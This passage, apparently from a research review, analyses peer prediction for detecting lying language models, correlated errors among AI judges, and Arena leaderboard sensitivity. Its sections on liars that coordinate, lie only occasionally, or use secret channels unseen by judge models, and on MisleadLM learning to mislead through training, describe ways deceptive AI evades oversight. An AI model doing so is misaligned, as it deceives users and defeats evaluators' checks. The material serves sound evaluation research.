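The three example questions in the expert's prompt are a better explanation of the reversal. If both models lied in all three, a capable expert can learn to expect another lie and to use the source's lie to guess what kind of lie the target will tell, which would raise S_DD. SmolLM-360M may be too weak to learn this from three examples.

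The theory for yes/no questions suggested that a weak expert would do worse than a strong one when most of the pool lies, but the weak expert, SmolLM, did better. The likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues asked for free-text answers, which leave many ways to be wrong. Being able to predict one liar's false answer doesn't help an expert much in predicting another liar's different one, unless the expert can recognise what the two answers have in common.

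Disagreement among the lies can't explain the difference between the experts by itself, since both scored lies from copies of Llama given the same kind of prompt. It can only explain the difference in combination with some property of the expert. But Mistral-7B and SmolLM-360M differ in size, developer and training all at once, and both saw example questions. The comparison doesn't vary the examples separately or measure how often two liars told the same lie. Any of these factors could be responsible, as could the pairing of each model with itself if the scores include it.

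### Pools of one honest and one deceptive model

A larger set of results from Qiu and colleagues helps show how much the expert's size matters. They put an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model in a pool of two and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. They did this for six participant models and six experts.

| Expert | Lowest share of questions won by the honest copy | Highest share | Average over six participants |
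|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.1% | 67.3% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7% | 80.6% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% | 70.2% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.0% | 78.8% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66.5% | 80.3% | 73% |
| SmolLM-360M | 54.1% | 80.4% | 70% |

SmolLM-360M does best when it scores copies of Qwen2.5-3B, where the honest copy wins on 80.4% of questions. When Mistral-7B scores copies of itself, the honest copy wins on 53.1%. When Qwen2.5-3B scores copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy wins on 44.3%, so the deceptive copy usually wins. The margins of error are at most one percentage point, so chance does not explain these differences.

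Qiu and colleagues claim that resistance to deception increases as the expert gets weaker relative to the participants. On average, the honest copy wins on about 73% of questions when the expert is clearly smaller than the participants and about 65% when it is clearly larger, which fits the claim. But the best expert on average is Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two largest, and the highest single figure comes from it scoring a model a fifth of its size. Part of the small experts' apparent advantage also comes from differences between the participants. The two smallest participants are the hardest to tell apart from their lying copies, perhaps because their honest answers are so often wrong. Most of the experts that scored them were larger, which lowers the average for larger experts.

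Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are almost the same size, but their averages differ by 12 points. The failure in the four-model pool could therefore be due to a weakness of Mistral in particular rather than of strong experts in general. Repeating that test with Qwen2.5-7B as the expert would help show which explanation is correct.

In theory, the two models in a pool of two should tie, but the example about the best evidence rule shows how far a real expert can depart from this. The false answer lowers the log-probability of the two honest answers by 16.4 and 5.0, while the honest answers raise that of the false one by 4.2 and 8.2. The example also counts each model's pairing with itself, which adds 15.9 and 24.3 to the honest models' scores and only 4.7 to the deceptive model's. Both departures from the theory favour the honest models here, but they need not do so for every expert, and apparently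 did not when Qwen2.5-3B scored Qwen2.5-7B.

An expert that does well in a pool of two may still fail in a larger one. A pool with one honest and one deceptive model has no pairings between two deceptive models, so the result doesn't measure S_DD. In pools of two, Mistral put the honest copy ahead more often than not for all six participants, but it favoured the deceptive copies when two of four Llama copies were deceptive.

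### Comparing a model with itself

All the results so far compare honest and deceptive models within the same run. Qiu and colleagues also make a counterfactual comparison between one participant's score when it is honest and its score when it lies, while the others behave the same. With SmolLM as the expert, honesty scored higher than lying in this comparison in all three pools, even the one with three liars.

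The two comparisons can disagree because some models score higher than others whether or not they lie. Suppose a strong model scores 10 when honest and 7 when lying, and a weak one scores 5 and 2. Each scores 3 points lower when it lies, but if only the strong model lies, it still ranks first, with 7 against 5.

The ranking and the incentive to be honest can also disagree among copies of one model, because a model that changes its behaviour also changes the mix of the pool. In the invented example with S_DD at 0, three deceptive models and one honest model all score zero, so the ranking is uninformative. If one of the deceptive models became honest, it would have an honest peer and score 6 from that pairing. Becoming honest would therefore raise its score, even though the honest model already in the pool is not ahead. SmolLM's results with three deceptive models and one honest model look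 similar.

With S_DD at 8 and two deceptive models out of four, the deceptive models rank first, scoring 8 each against 6 for the honest ones. If one deceptive model became honest, it would have two honest peers and its score would rise to 12. If one honest model became deceptive instead, it would have two deceptive peers and its score would rise to 16. A counterfactual test can therefore favor honesty or deception, depending on which model switches. Qiu and colleagues describe the switch from deceptive to honest in one place and from honest to deceptive in another, so a replication should report the two separately.

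Only the comparison within one run matters for ranking models. If a deceptive model ranks first among four, knowing that it would have scored even higher by telling the truth does not help an evaluator pick the most trustworthy one.

Qiu and colleagues train on the ranking within one run. For each question, they collect answers from several participants and train the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. If lies regularly scored highest, this would teach the model to lie. The counterfactual comparison would matter for training if each model learned from its own score instead, because the model would then move towards whichever behaviour gives it a higher score.

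That evidently didn't happen in their main training test. Training on deceptive answers had lowered the accuracy of a copy of Llama from 50.8% to 34.2%, and in the test it recovered to 43.2%. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is even smaller than the expert in the composition test. The result is encouraging for pools in which honest answers usually score highest, but it doesn't show what the same procedure would do with an expert like Mistral and a pool that is half deceptive.

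### Larger pools

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of participants, using pools of 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies of Llama-3.1-8B and smaller pools of Google's Gemma 2 models. They fitted a logistic regression to turn each participant's score into a probability that the participant was honest, then measured the error in those probabilities with cross-entropy loss. Always guessing 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Scores from larger pools predicted honesty better.

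As a baseline, they had the same experts mark each answer directly from 1 to 10. These marks don't depend on the pool, but they did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the size of the expert. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. So in this setting it may be worth accepting scores that depend on the pool, as long as the pool is not too deceptive for the expert in use.

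A larger pool could help for at least two reasons. First, with more targets, each source's score averages over more pairings, so it is less noisy. Second, going from one honest and one deceptive model to eight of each adds pairings within each group, though whether these help depends on S_HH and S_DD. In the invented example with S_DD at 8, a pool split evenly between the two groups would favour the deceptive models more reliably as it grew. Adding models therefore doesn't protect the scores if many of them lie in similar ways.

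The benefit also varied widely by subject. With SmolLM-360M as the expert and Llama copies as participants, the scores separated honest from deceptive answers better in science, technology and mathematics than elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models have more similar expectations in those subjects, so a smaller pool is enough, but they acknowledge that this is a guess. Alternatively, a false step in a calculation may make the rest of the answer harder to predict than a false claim in history does.

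### Liars that coordinate

The composition experiments, like the theorems, don't include deceptive models that coordinate. They use several copies with the same deceptive prompt. The copies have no advance access to each other's answers and no way to agree on a particular false one. Coordinated models could choose one wrong answer in advance and all defend it, which would raise S_DD to about its maximum.

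In the slides for a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues propose using a large, diverse pool to make collusion harder, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They also suggest adding people to the pool. In the paper, they hope for guarantees like those of Byzantine fault tolerance, which keeps a network working when some of its machines fail or send false messages. Such guarantees normally hold only while the faulty machines are a minority, so they would be unlikely to protect a pool in which most models are deceptive.

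Crowdsourcing workers who copy from a language model pose a closely related problem. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper mentioned with the theory, explains the remedy in detail. The organizer compares only questions to which its own language model gave the same label. A worker gains a point for agreeing with a colleague on one question, and loses a point if the worker's answer to that question matches the colleague's answer to a different one. If the language model labels two comments "toxic", two workers who copy it will write "toxic" both times, so they gain and lose equally and score zero. Workers who read the comments agree more often about the same comment than across different comments, so their scores stay positive.

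The remedy works well against workers who do some tasks honestly and copy or guess the rest. It is much less reliable against workers who do the task and then decide how to alter the answer. For that case, Zhang and colleagues need the workers' copied answers to be almost uncorrelated after accounting for the organizer's label. When they checked this with five commonly used language models on two sets of subjective labels, some correlation usually remained. They conclude that detecting arbitrary cheating may require checking many answers against the truth.

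A deceptive AI model is one of the harder cases, because it may work out what it believes and then report something else. Unlike an organizer of crowd work, an evaluator can run a copy of the suspected model and prompt it to lie. Those lies would provide the samples this approach needs, but the approach would catch only lies that resemble them.

Changing the formula for the score doesn't remove the problem. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and Han (2025) have models built on different base models evaluate one another, and reward them using a different measure of mutual information. They prove that models which learn from these rewards converge to a truthful equilibrium. But a model instructed to lie isn't learning from its rewards, so the proof doesn't cover a pool with two or three such models.

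Models may also start to coordinate without anyone asking them to. In tests of AI agents that work together on a task, *Colosseum* (2026) gave two of the agents a secret channel. More than half of the models tested gained an advantage from it with ordinary prompts, and judge models detected only a small share of these cases. The result matters for peer prediction because the theory assumes that participants answer independently, although the agents in these tests were not scored that way.

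Deceptive models may also lie only some of the time. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) simulates human reviewers who favour their own group and mark down everyone else. Some of these colluders do this only half the time, at random, and otherwise review honestly, which makes them harder to detect from averages. A model that lies on one question in ten would be similarly hard to find from its average peer prediction score, and it would usually answer all three of the expert's example questions honestly.

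### How far the results apply

The composition experiments used one participant model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and dates from 2024. Qiu and colleagues scored models of up to 405 billion parameters, but only to see whether larger models score higher. The largest model they prompted to lie in their main deception tests was Gemma2-27B. A current frontier model would presumably tell more convincing lies than one about a mind-reading specialist. Such lies could be harder to predict from honest answers, or they could resemble one another more because few falsehoods are really convincing. These two possibilities would change the scores in different directions.

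In the experiments that varied the number of liars, each pool had four models, so each additional liar raised the deceptive share by 25 percentage points. Those steps are too coarse to locate a turning point precisely. With Mistral it lies above a quarter and no higher than a half, and with SmolLM it could be anywhere above a half or not exist. The liars also lied on every question because a prompt told them to. In other tests, Qiu and colleagues used mixed model families and a model that became misleading through ordinary training, but they did not vary the number of liars step by step.

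### Testing one's own pool

The turning point depends on the expert and on how the lies relate to one another, so an evaluator who wants to rely on peer prediction should measure it for their own models and questions. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert in a similar way, by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. Varying the number of liars takes little extra work, because the score for a pairing depends only on the source, the target, the expert and the example questions. Once the evaluator has scored each pairing, they can work out the results for any pool by adding up the scores of the pairings in it.

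For a pool of four models, the test could go as follows.

1. Collect at least 100 questions with known answers that resemble the real ones. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell 65% from chance but not 55%. For that one needs about 400.
2. Have each model answer every question twice, once honestly and once with a prompt to deceive, and clean all the answers in the same way. Check against the key that the lies are in fact false, and count how often two liars give the same wrong answer.
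3. Score every pairing of the eight answers with each candidate expert. Going by the running times that Qiu and colleagues report, 100 questions should take between one and four hours on one data-centre GPU with a 7B expert, and less with a smaller one.
4. Work out the scores for all 16 combinations of honest and lying models, both with and without the pairings of each model with itself. If the order depends on those self-pairings, it doesn't come from what the models reveal about one another.
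5. For each number of liars, record how often an honest model outranks a deceptive one. Then make the counterfactual comparison by switching one model at a time, with separate results for honest models that turn to lying and liars that turn honest.

Using all four models matters because copies of one model could hide the effects of differences in ability. For example, a strong liar might outrank a weak honest model in every combination. The evaluator uses the known answers only to check the planted lies, and already knows which models are lying because it told them to.

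Two more runs would cover the cases Qiu and colleagues left out. In one, the evaluator picks a wrong answer for each question and tells all the liars to defend it, to test how well the expert performs when they coordinate. In the other, the liars answer the three example questions honestly and lie only on the question being scored. An expert that fails in either run could still be useful, but only if the evaluator has some other reason to think that most of the models in the pool are honest.

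## Experiments with models of different families and abilities

In the experiments that varied the number of liars, every participant was a copy of one Llama model. Copies write alike and share many beliefs, so peer prediction might only measure how closely an answer resembles the majority's. Honest answers tend to resemble one another, and so do dishonest answers to the same prompt. If most of the pool is honest, a score that rewards resemblance will rank the honest models first without detecting honesty. Qiu and colleagues raise this objection and accept that, if true, it would greatly reduce the method's value.

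They name two ways to remove the effect. An evaluator can use models from different families, so that the honest models no longer share a style, or use equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, so that there is no majority for a model to resemble.

### Three families, each honest and deceptive

Qiu and colleagues used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, each in an honest and a deceptive version. This pool of six models meets both conditions. They measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones, first across all six models and then within each family. The comparison within a family matters because one family's answers may be easier to predict than another's, whether or not they are true. The scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was weaker, as they did with copies of a single model.

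There was enough computing power for only two runs of this design. The second run kept the three honest models and only the deceptive Llama, so honest models were the majority again. The reply to the objection therefore rests mainly on one pool, which can't show how much the result depends on the choice of families.

With three honest and three deceptive models, the earlier formula for the honest models' lead becomes

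$$\text{honest lead}=\frac{2\,(S_{HH}-S_{DD})+3\,(S_{HD}-S_{DH})}{5}$$

The second bracket is zero if pairing an honest answer with a lie gives the same score in both directions. The honest models then score higher only if their answers predict one another better than the lies predict one another. This is likely when models from three developers describe the same facts but invent different falsehoods.

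The score can favour honest models even when they aren't the majority, but it may do so by rewarding whichever group's answers have more in common. In a mixed pool, that is usually the honest group. Equal numbers don't guarantee that honest models score higher, though, because when Mistral scored two honest and two deceptive copies of Llama, the deceptive copies did better.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) describes the same worry in a model of human reviewers. Each reviewer can work to learn an object's true quality, or can use a second piece of information that takes no effort to get, is irrelevant to quality and is identical for everyone. Reviewers who use the second can agree perfectly without looking at the object. Language models could likewise agree because of shared phrasing and misconceptions. Mixing model families should make the phrasing more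 varied, but models from different families can still share misconceptions.

Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a model that nobody had told to lie. Wen and colleagues trained it from Llama 2 7B in 2024 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly, and it learned to mislead people as a result. Plain Llama 2 7B served as its honest counterpart. Weaker experts were again better at telling the two apart.

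Using MisleadLM is more realistic than prompting a model to give false answers, but the comparison is harder to interpret. The same training may have changed the length, tone or layout of MisleadLM's answers, and any of these could affect how well they predict other answers. A better control would be a version of Llama 2 that had gone through similar training without learning to mislead.

### Do more accurate models score higher?

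An evaluator also wants the scores to rank honest models by ability. Qiu and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, with Mistral-7B as the expert. The 405B model tended to score above the 70B model, which tended to score above the 8B model.

In theory, the pairing between two models doesn't affect which of them ranks higher, so whether the 405B model outranks the 70B model should depend on which better predicts the 8B model's answers. If all models err independently, more accurate models predict those answers better. But if the 70B model shared enough of the 8B model's mistakes, it could outrank a more accurate 405B model.

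Qiu and colleagues also tested whether higher-scoring answers were more often correct, this time with participants of 0.5B to 8B parameters. A correlation of 1 would mean that score and correctness matched perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct marking by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360M | 0.098 | −0.014 |
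| 0.5B | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1B | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction does best with a 0.5B expert, a size at which direct marking is useless. With a 7B expert, wrong answers score higher on average than right ones, and chance doesn't explain this because the margins of error are about 0.01. A 7B judge that simply marks the answers does better than peer prediction with an expert of any size.

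The low correlations are partly an artefact, as Qiu and colleagues caution, but the effect is too small to explain the table. Correctness is either 0 or 1 while the score is continuous, so the correlation stays below 1 even if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. With such perfect separation and scores that followed a bell curve, the correlation would be 0.80 if half of the answers were right and 0.70 if only a fifth were. The artefact also cannot turn a positive relation into a negative one.

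They suggest comparing average scores with average accuracy by domain instead, which gives a correlation of 0.50. But those averages come from the test with the three large Llama models, so the correlation doesn't show that a 7B expert works on small participants.

The correlation also differs greatly between subjects.

| Subject | Correlation of score with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
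| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Science and technology overall | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The first overall category has 123 data points and the second has 132. The total of 255 equals 85 domains times three models, so each point seems to be one model's result in one domain. A high correlation could therefore arise because some domains are both easy and predictable, which raises every model's score and accuracy without showing which model is better. A second chart, which is more relevant to ranking, compares the gap between two models' scores with the gap between their accuracies in each domain. These gaps are positively correlated for every pair of models.

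A negative correlation means that scores tend to be higher where accuracy is lower. If the general-knowledge correlation also held between models, and scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, the less accurate of two models would get the higher score about 69% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the more accurate model would get the higher score in mathematics 79% of the time.

The general-knowledge correlation may be due to chance, though. If the category covers only three domains, it has nine data points, and chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in eight. An evaluator should check the correlation's sign on labelled questions from each subject, since an average over all subjects could hide a reversal in one of them.

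### Adding experts

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the combined scores of a group of experts predicted honesty better than the scores of the group's best member. Groups of three or more tended to do better, and their advantage grew with the number of experts.

The gain depended on how much weight each expert received. An expert of size *s* had a weight proportional to *s* raised to the power α. This power was usually negative because weak experts had done better. The advantage grew fastest at α = −1, which gives experts of 135M, 1.5B and 7B about 90%, 8% and 2% of the weight, respectively. Other values of α did worse, and for some of them, adding experts could reduce accuracy.

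A model's size is only a rough guide to its quality as an expert. In the pools of one honest and one deceptive model, Qwen2.5-7B was the best expert on average, yet this rule would give it almost no weight. An evaluator with some labelled questions could instead set the weights from each expert's actual performance. Adding experts also doesn't help when the participants share a mistake that every expert can easily predict, because all the experts will reward it.

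### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on a HELM leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

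Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when they had different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern in capable models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. These shared errors are a problem for peer prediction, which is mainly meant to evaluate the strongest models.

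Models agree partly because some wrong options are tempting to all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models' mistakes on each question to estimate how often a given pair should agree. This correction helps to find models that are unusually alike. The cause of the agreement matters little for peer prediction, because when two models choose the same tempting wrong option, each one's answer still helps to predict the other's.

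Recent models still share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the majority often outvoted a correct answer.

Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other work and a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

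### Ten models with shared errors

An invented example shows how shared errors affect the strength of agreement as evidence. Ten models answer yes/no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong together on about one question in ten million, and when all ten agree, the chance that they are wrong is about one in a million.

Now suppose that on a fifth of the questions all ten models give the same answer because they learned it from the same source, and that this answer is right 80% of the time. On the other questions they still make mistakes independently. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall, but all ten are now wrong together on 4% of questions. When all ten agree, the chance that they are wrong is 14%, not much better than the 20% for a single model.

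The correlation between any two models' errors in this example is 0.2. For *n* models with an average error correlation of ρ, statisticians summarize the loss as an effective number of independent models:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 3.6 independent models. A hundred would count as about 4.8, and the total would stay below 5 however many were added.

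*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of AI judges that choose the better of two answers. The study made ten judges by giving five open-weight models two kinds of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The table compares several panels of judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test in which the better answer is known.

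| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models from different companies share more of their errors than the three Gemini models do. Errors by frontier and open-weight models are only weakly correlated (0.07 on average), which is why the mixed panel has the highest effective number, a measure of how much separate evidence the judges provide. Even so, a majority vote of the three frontier judges is more accurate than the mixed panel's. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a panel's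 vote will be.

The researchers had expected stronger correlations within model families than between them. They found this on one dataset, but on RewardBench the correlations were slightly stronger between families. An evaluator therefore can't assume that five models from five companies are independent sources.

Two studies of language inference, in which models decide whether one sentence follows from another, give even lower numbers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families counted as about two, and judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 counted as only 2.0 to 2.2. People also often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

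*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can identify correct reasoning better than models trained to grade each step. The paper examines six cases in which all four of its models agreed on an answer that didn't match the answer key. In two, the answer was right but in an unexpected format. In the other four, the models shared a convention that differed from the key's, such as giving an energy per mole instead of per gram.

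### The correct outlier

If most models share a mistake, a model that avoids it will disagree with them. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which three AI agents, running on the same model but playing different specialists, examined a brain scan. The radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles. The cardiology and internal medicine agents called the ventricles normal, and the system adopted their answer because it took a majority vote without rechecking the image.

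Peer prediction can penalize a correct outlier in the same way. Suppose a pool contains five models from one family, each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and one outsider that is always right. As in the earlier examples, the expert expects any two models to agree 68% of the time. The table gives average scores per pairing for different correlations between the family members' errors.

| Error correlation within the family | Score of a family member | Score of the outsider |
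|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.157 |
| 0.56 | 0.192 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.277 | 0.157 |

The outsider, the only model that never errs, agrees with each family member 80% of the time in every row. When the correlation is above 0.375, the family members agree with one another more often than that, and the outsider comes last. An expert that knew exactly how often each pair agrees would reverse the order at the same correlation, because the family members' answers predict one another better than they predict the outsider's.

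Adding other models can correct the ranking. At a correlation of 0.56, adding two models that are right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of every other model's brings the outsider level with the family, and adding a third puts it clearly ahead. The added models help because they agree with the outsider more often than with the family, even though they are no more accurate than the family.

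This may be why the 7B expert gave higher scores to wrong answers. Three of the four participants in that test were Qwen2.5 models of 3B or smaller, and the fourth was Llama 3.1 8B. If the four formed one pool, a capable expert could have learned to predict the Qwen models from one another and given Llama low scores even when its answers were right. Rescoring the answers without two of the Qwen models would test this explanation.

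Direct marking has a similar limit. Kim and colleagues used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for marking the others. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, because it marked the mistakes they shared with the judge as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever the judge's own answer was wrong.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) gives outnumbered models a chance to correct the others by having all the models take turns writing a single answer. This greatly improved accuracy when instructions had led most of the models to favour the same wrong answer. Peer prediction can't use this method, because its guarantees depend on participants answering without seeing one another's work.

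*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) instead uses a few thousand labelled examples to train a system that combines the answers of several models. Such a system can learn in which subjects to follow the minority of models. Mixing Llama, Mistral and Qwen models made their errors more varied and their agreement more informative. An evaluator with fewer labels could at least measure how often the models share mistakes on a small test set, then leave out those that add little new evidence.

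### Peer prediction for people who differ in kind

Researchers faced the same problem with human participants. Schoenebeck and Yu's payment rule rewards honesty even when its three participants differ in how they form their opinions. But like Theorem 1, this guarantee doesn't cover rankings, so a less accurate participant may still earn more than a more accurate one.

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) starts from an earlier proof that a mechanism can't always make honesty strictly the best choice if it asks people only for their answers and doesn't know how different people's answers are distributed. Its remedy is to collect answers to many tasks, group people who answer alike, and learn how each group's answers relate to the other groups' answers.

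In one example, students grade essays. Some grade accurately, some give only the highest and lowest grades, and "contrarian" students give good essays bad grades and bad essays good ones. The mechanism might learn that an A from an accurate student and an E from a contrarian one indicate the same quality, and reward both. On eight datasets from crowd workers, a few groups were enough to keep the error from grouping small.

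This solves the incentive problem but makes deception harder to detect, because the mechanism would learn to reward a model that consistently inverted its answers, as it would a contrarian student. The method also doesn't help the correct outlier in the example, because family members that agree more closely with one another would still score higher.

*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) tested whether payments reflect the quality of answers, using simulated students and real peer-grading data from four semesters. Most existing mechanisms largely failed to do better than simple baselines, and those whose payments best reflected quality were highly vulnerable to strategic answers. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some mechanisms better at reflecting quality and less vulnerable to strategic answers.

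## Recalculated leaderboards: what happens when a model is removed or copied

Arena has published large samples of its votes, so researchers can test how a third model affects a real ranking. They delete one model and all its matches, refit the Bradley–Terry scores, and compare the order of the remaining models before and after. They can also copy a model together with its matches.

When a model is removed, every model below it moves up a place, even if it had no influence on their scores. Researchers therefore leave the removed model out of the old ranking too before comparing each model's old and new ranks.

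Deleting a model also deletes data, and rankings can be sensitive to small losses. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing just 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, chosen for their effect, changed the top-ranked model. Removing a model can delete thousands of votes, so two close competitors might swap places just because their scores became noisier. To control for this, researchers can delete the same number of votes at random. Only changes larger than those caused by random deletions are evidence that the particular model mattered.

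### Deleting models and families from Arena

Fleisig and colleagues used over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to find which family's presence raised each model's rank most and which lowered it most. A family could move a model 1 to 4 places in either direction.

Claude models had the strongest effect, causing the largest drop for 12 models and the largest rise for 10. This is probably because the strongest Claude model had played 14,000 matches, while no other model had played more than about 10,000. Some models also benefited from others in their own family. Claude 3 Sonnet ranked two places higher when the other Claude models were included, and one Gemma variant gained two places from the other Gemmas. Random deletions could explain some of these changes, but not the gains due to the ChatGPT, Llama and Command-R families.

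About 23 of the 55 models (42%) ranked at least one place higher because one other model was on the leaderboard, though it was not the same model in every case. The most influential, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised six models by one to three places each.

For 38% of the models, deleting a single model had a larger effect than random deletion did in any of five trials. Five trials are too few to set a firm limit, because a deletion with no special effect would still exceed all five up to one time in six. Each model also had 54 possible deletions, so some of the 38% could be luck.

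In another respect, the control is stricter than it needs to be. Deleting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14,000 matches removes 14,000 results from the other models' records, one per match. Deleting 14,000 random matches removes nearly twice as many, because most of those matches are between two other models. So some models probably do affect the order of others on Arena, but the exact share is uncertain.

### Which deletions matter

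Refitting the scores after every deletion takes time on a large leaderboard. Oyarhoseini and colleagues use a shortcut, the *influence approximation*, which also shows why removing some models changes the scores more than removing others.

Although the fit matches each model's total wins, a model's results against one particular opponent can still be better or worse than predicted. In the earlier three-model example, A won six fewer matches against C than the fit predicted, and B won six more. Deleting C removes that shortfall and that surplus, so A should rise and B should fall. The approximation turns these differences into new scores:

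$$\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\hat\theta-H^{-1}\sum_{n}(y_n-p_n)\,x_n$$

The sum runs over the deleted matches. For each match, y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, p is the predicted chance that it would win, and x contains +1 for the first model and −1 for the second. H measures how tightly the data constrain the scores, so the same difference between y and p changes the scores less when there are more matches. A second step corrects the estimate using only the matches that remain.

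With C in the record, B leads A by about 27 points. The first step puts A ahead by about 2 points, and the second increases that lead to 14, matching the result of an exact refit.

Deleting a model changes the other models' scores only if that model did unexpectedly well against some opponents and unexpectedly badly against others. If its results against every opponent matched the predictions, deleting it wouldn't change any other score, however strong it was.

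In each of seven datasets, two of them from sport, Oyarhoseini and colleagues used the approximation to find the most influential competitor, then deleted it and measured the result.

| Dataset | Matches | Share deleted | Competitors that changed rank | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| Arena, verdicts by an AI judge | 49,938 | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
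| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 30.3% | 0 | 0 places |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 24.1% | 2 | 2 places |

Deleting one of the 64 models in the Arena record with human votes changed the rank of 28 others, but most of these changes must have been small. The reported change in rank correlation implies that only about 29 of the 1,953 pairs of remaining models swapped order, and at least ten of those swaps involved the model that moved ten places. The deletion would rarely matter to someone comparing two models far apart in the ranking, though it might matter to a developer hoping to move from eighth place to seventh.

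The paper also reports up to six changes in top-10 membership, but this is probably the number of top-10 competitors whose rank changed, not the number that entered or left. The paper reports two such changes for tennis, where only nine players remained and so all of them were in the top 10.

These results have no control that deletes the same amount of data at random. On Arena, deleting 6.2% of the record removes about 3,600 votes, and some of the 28 changes could be due to that loss alone. In a separate test, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes barely affected the ranking, but they changed at most 30 matches.

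In the study, the number of matches a competitor had played was the best predictor of its influence, but the correlation was only 0.41, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation. The most influential basketball team had played 0.5% of the games, compared with an average of 4% across the 50 teams. An operator therefore can't find the influential models just by looking for those with the most votes.

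### Adding ten copies

In theory, copies of a model can raise a competitor that does especially well against it. To see how large this effect could be, Fleisig and colleagues took each of the 55 models, chose the model whose copies would help it most, added as many as ten copies with all of the original's matches, and refitted the scores. The gain was usually between one and seven places, but one model rose 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and another, dbrx-instruct-preview, rose from 49th to 39th.

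Models were easiest to move up the leaderboard when they stood just below a cluster of slightly stronger ones. The best predictors of the gain were the number of models within 50 points above and the gap to the next model up. A gain of 15 places is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, because a small change in score can move a model past a whole cluster.

The average model had played at least 3,600 matches, so ten copies of it would also add at least 36,000 matches to a record of little more than 100,000.

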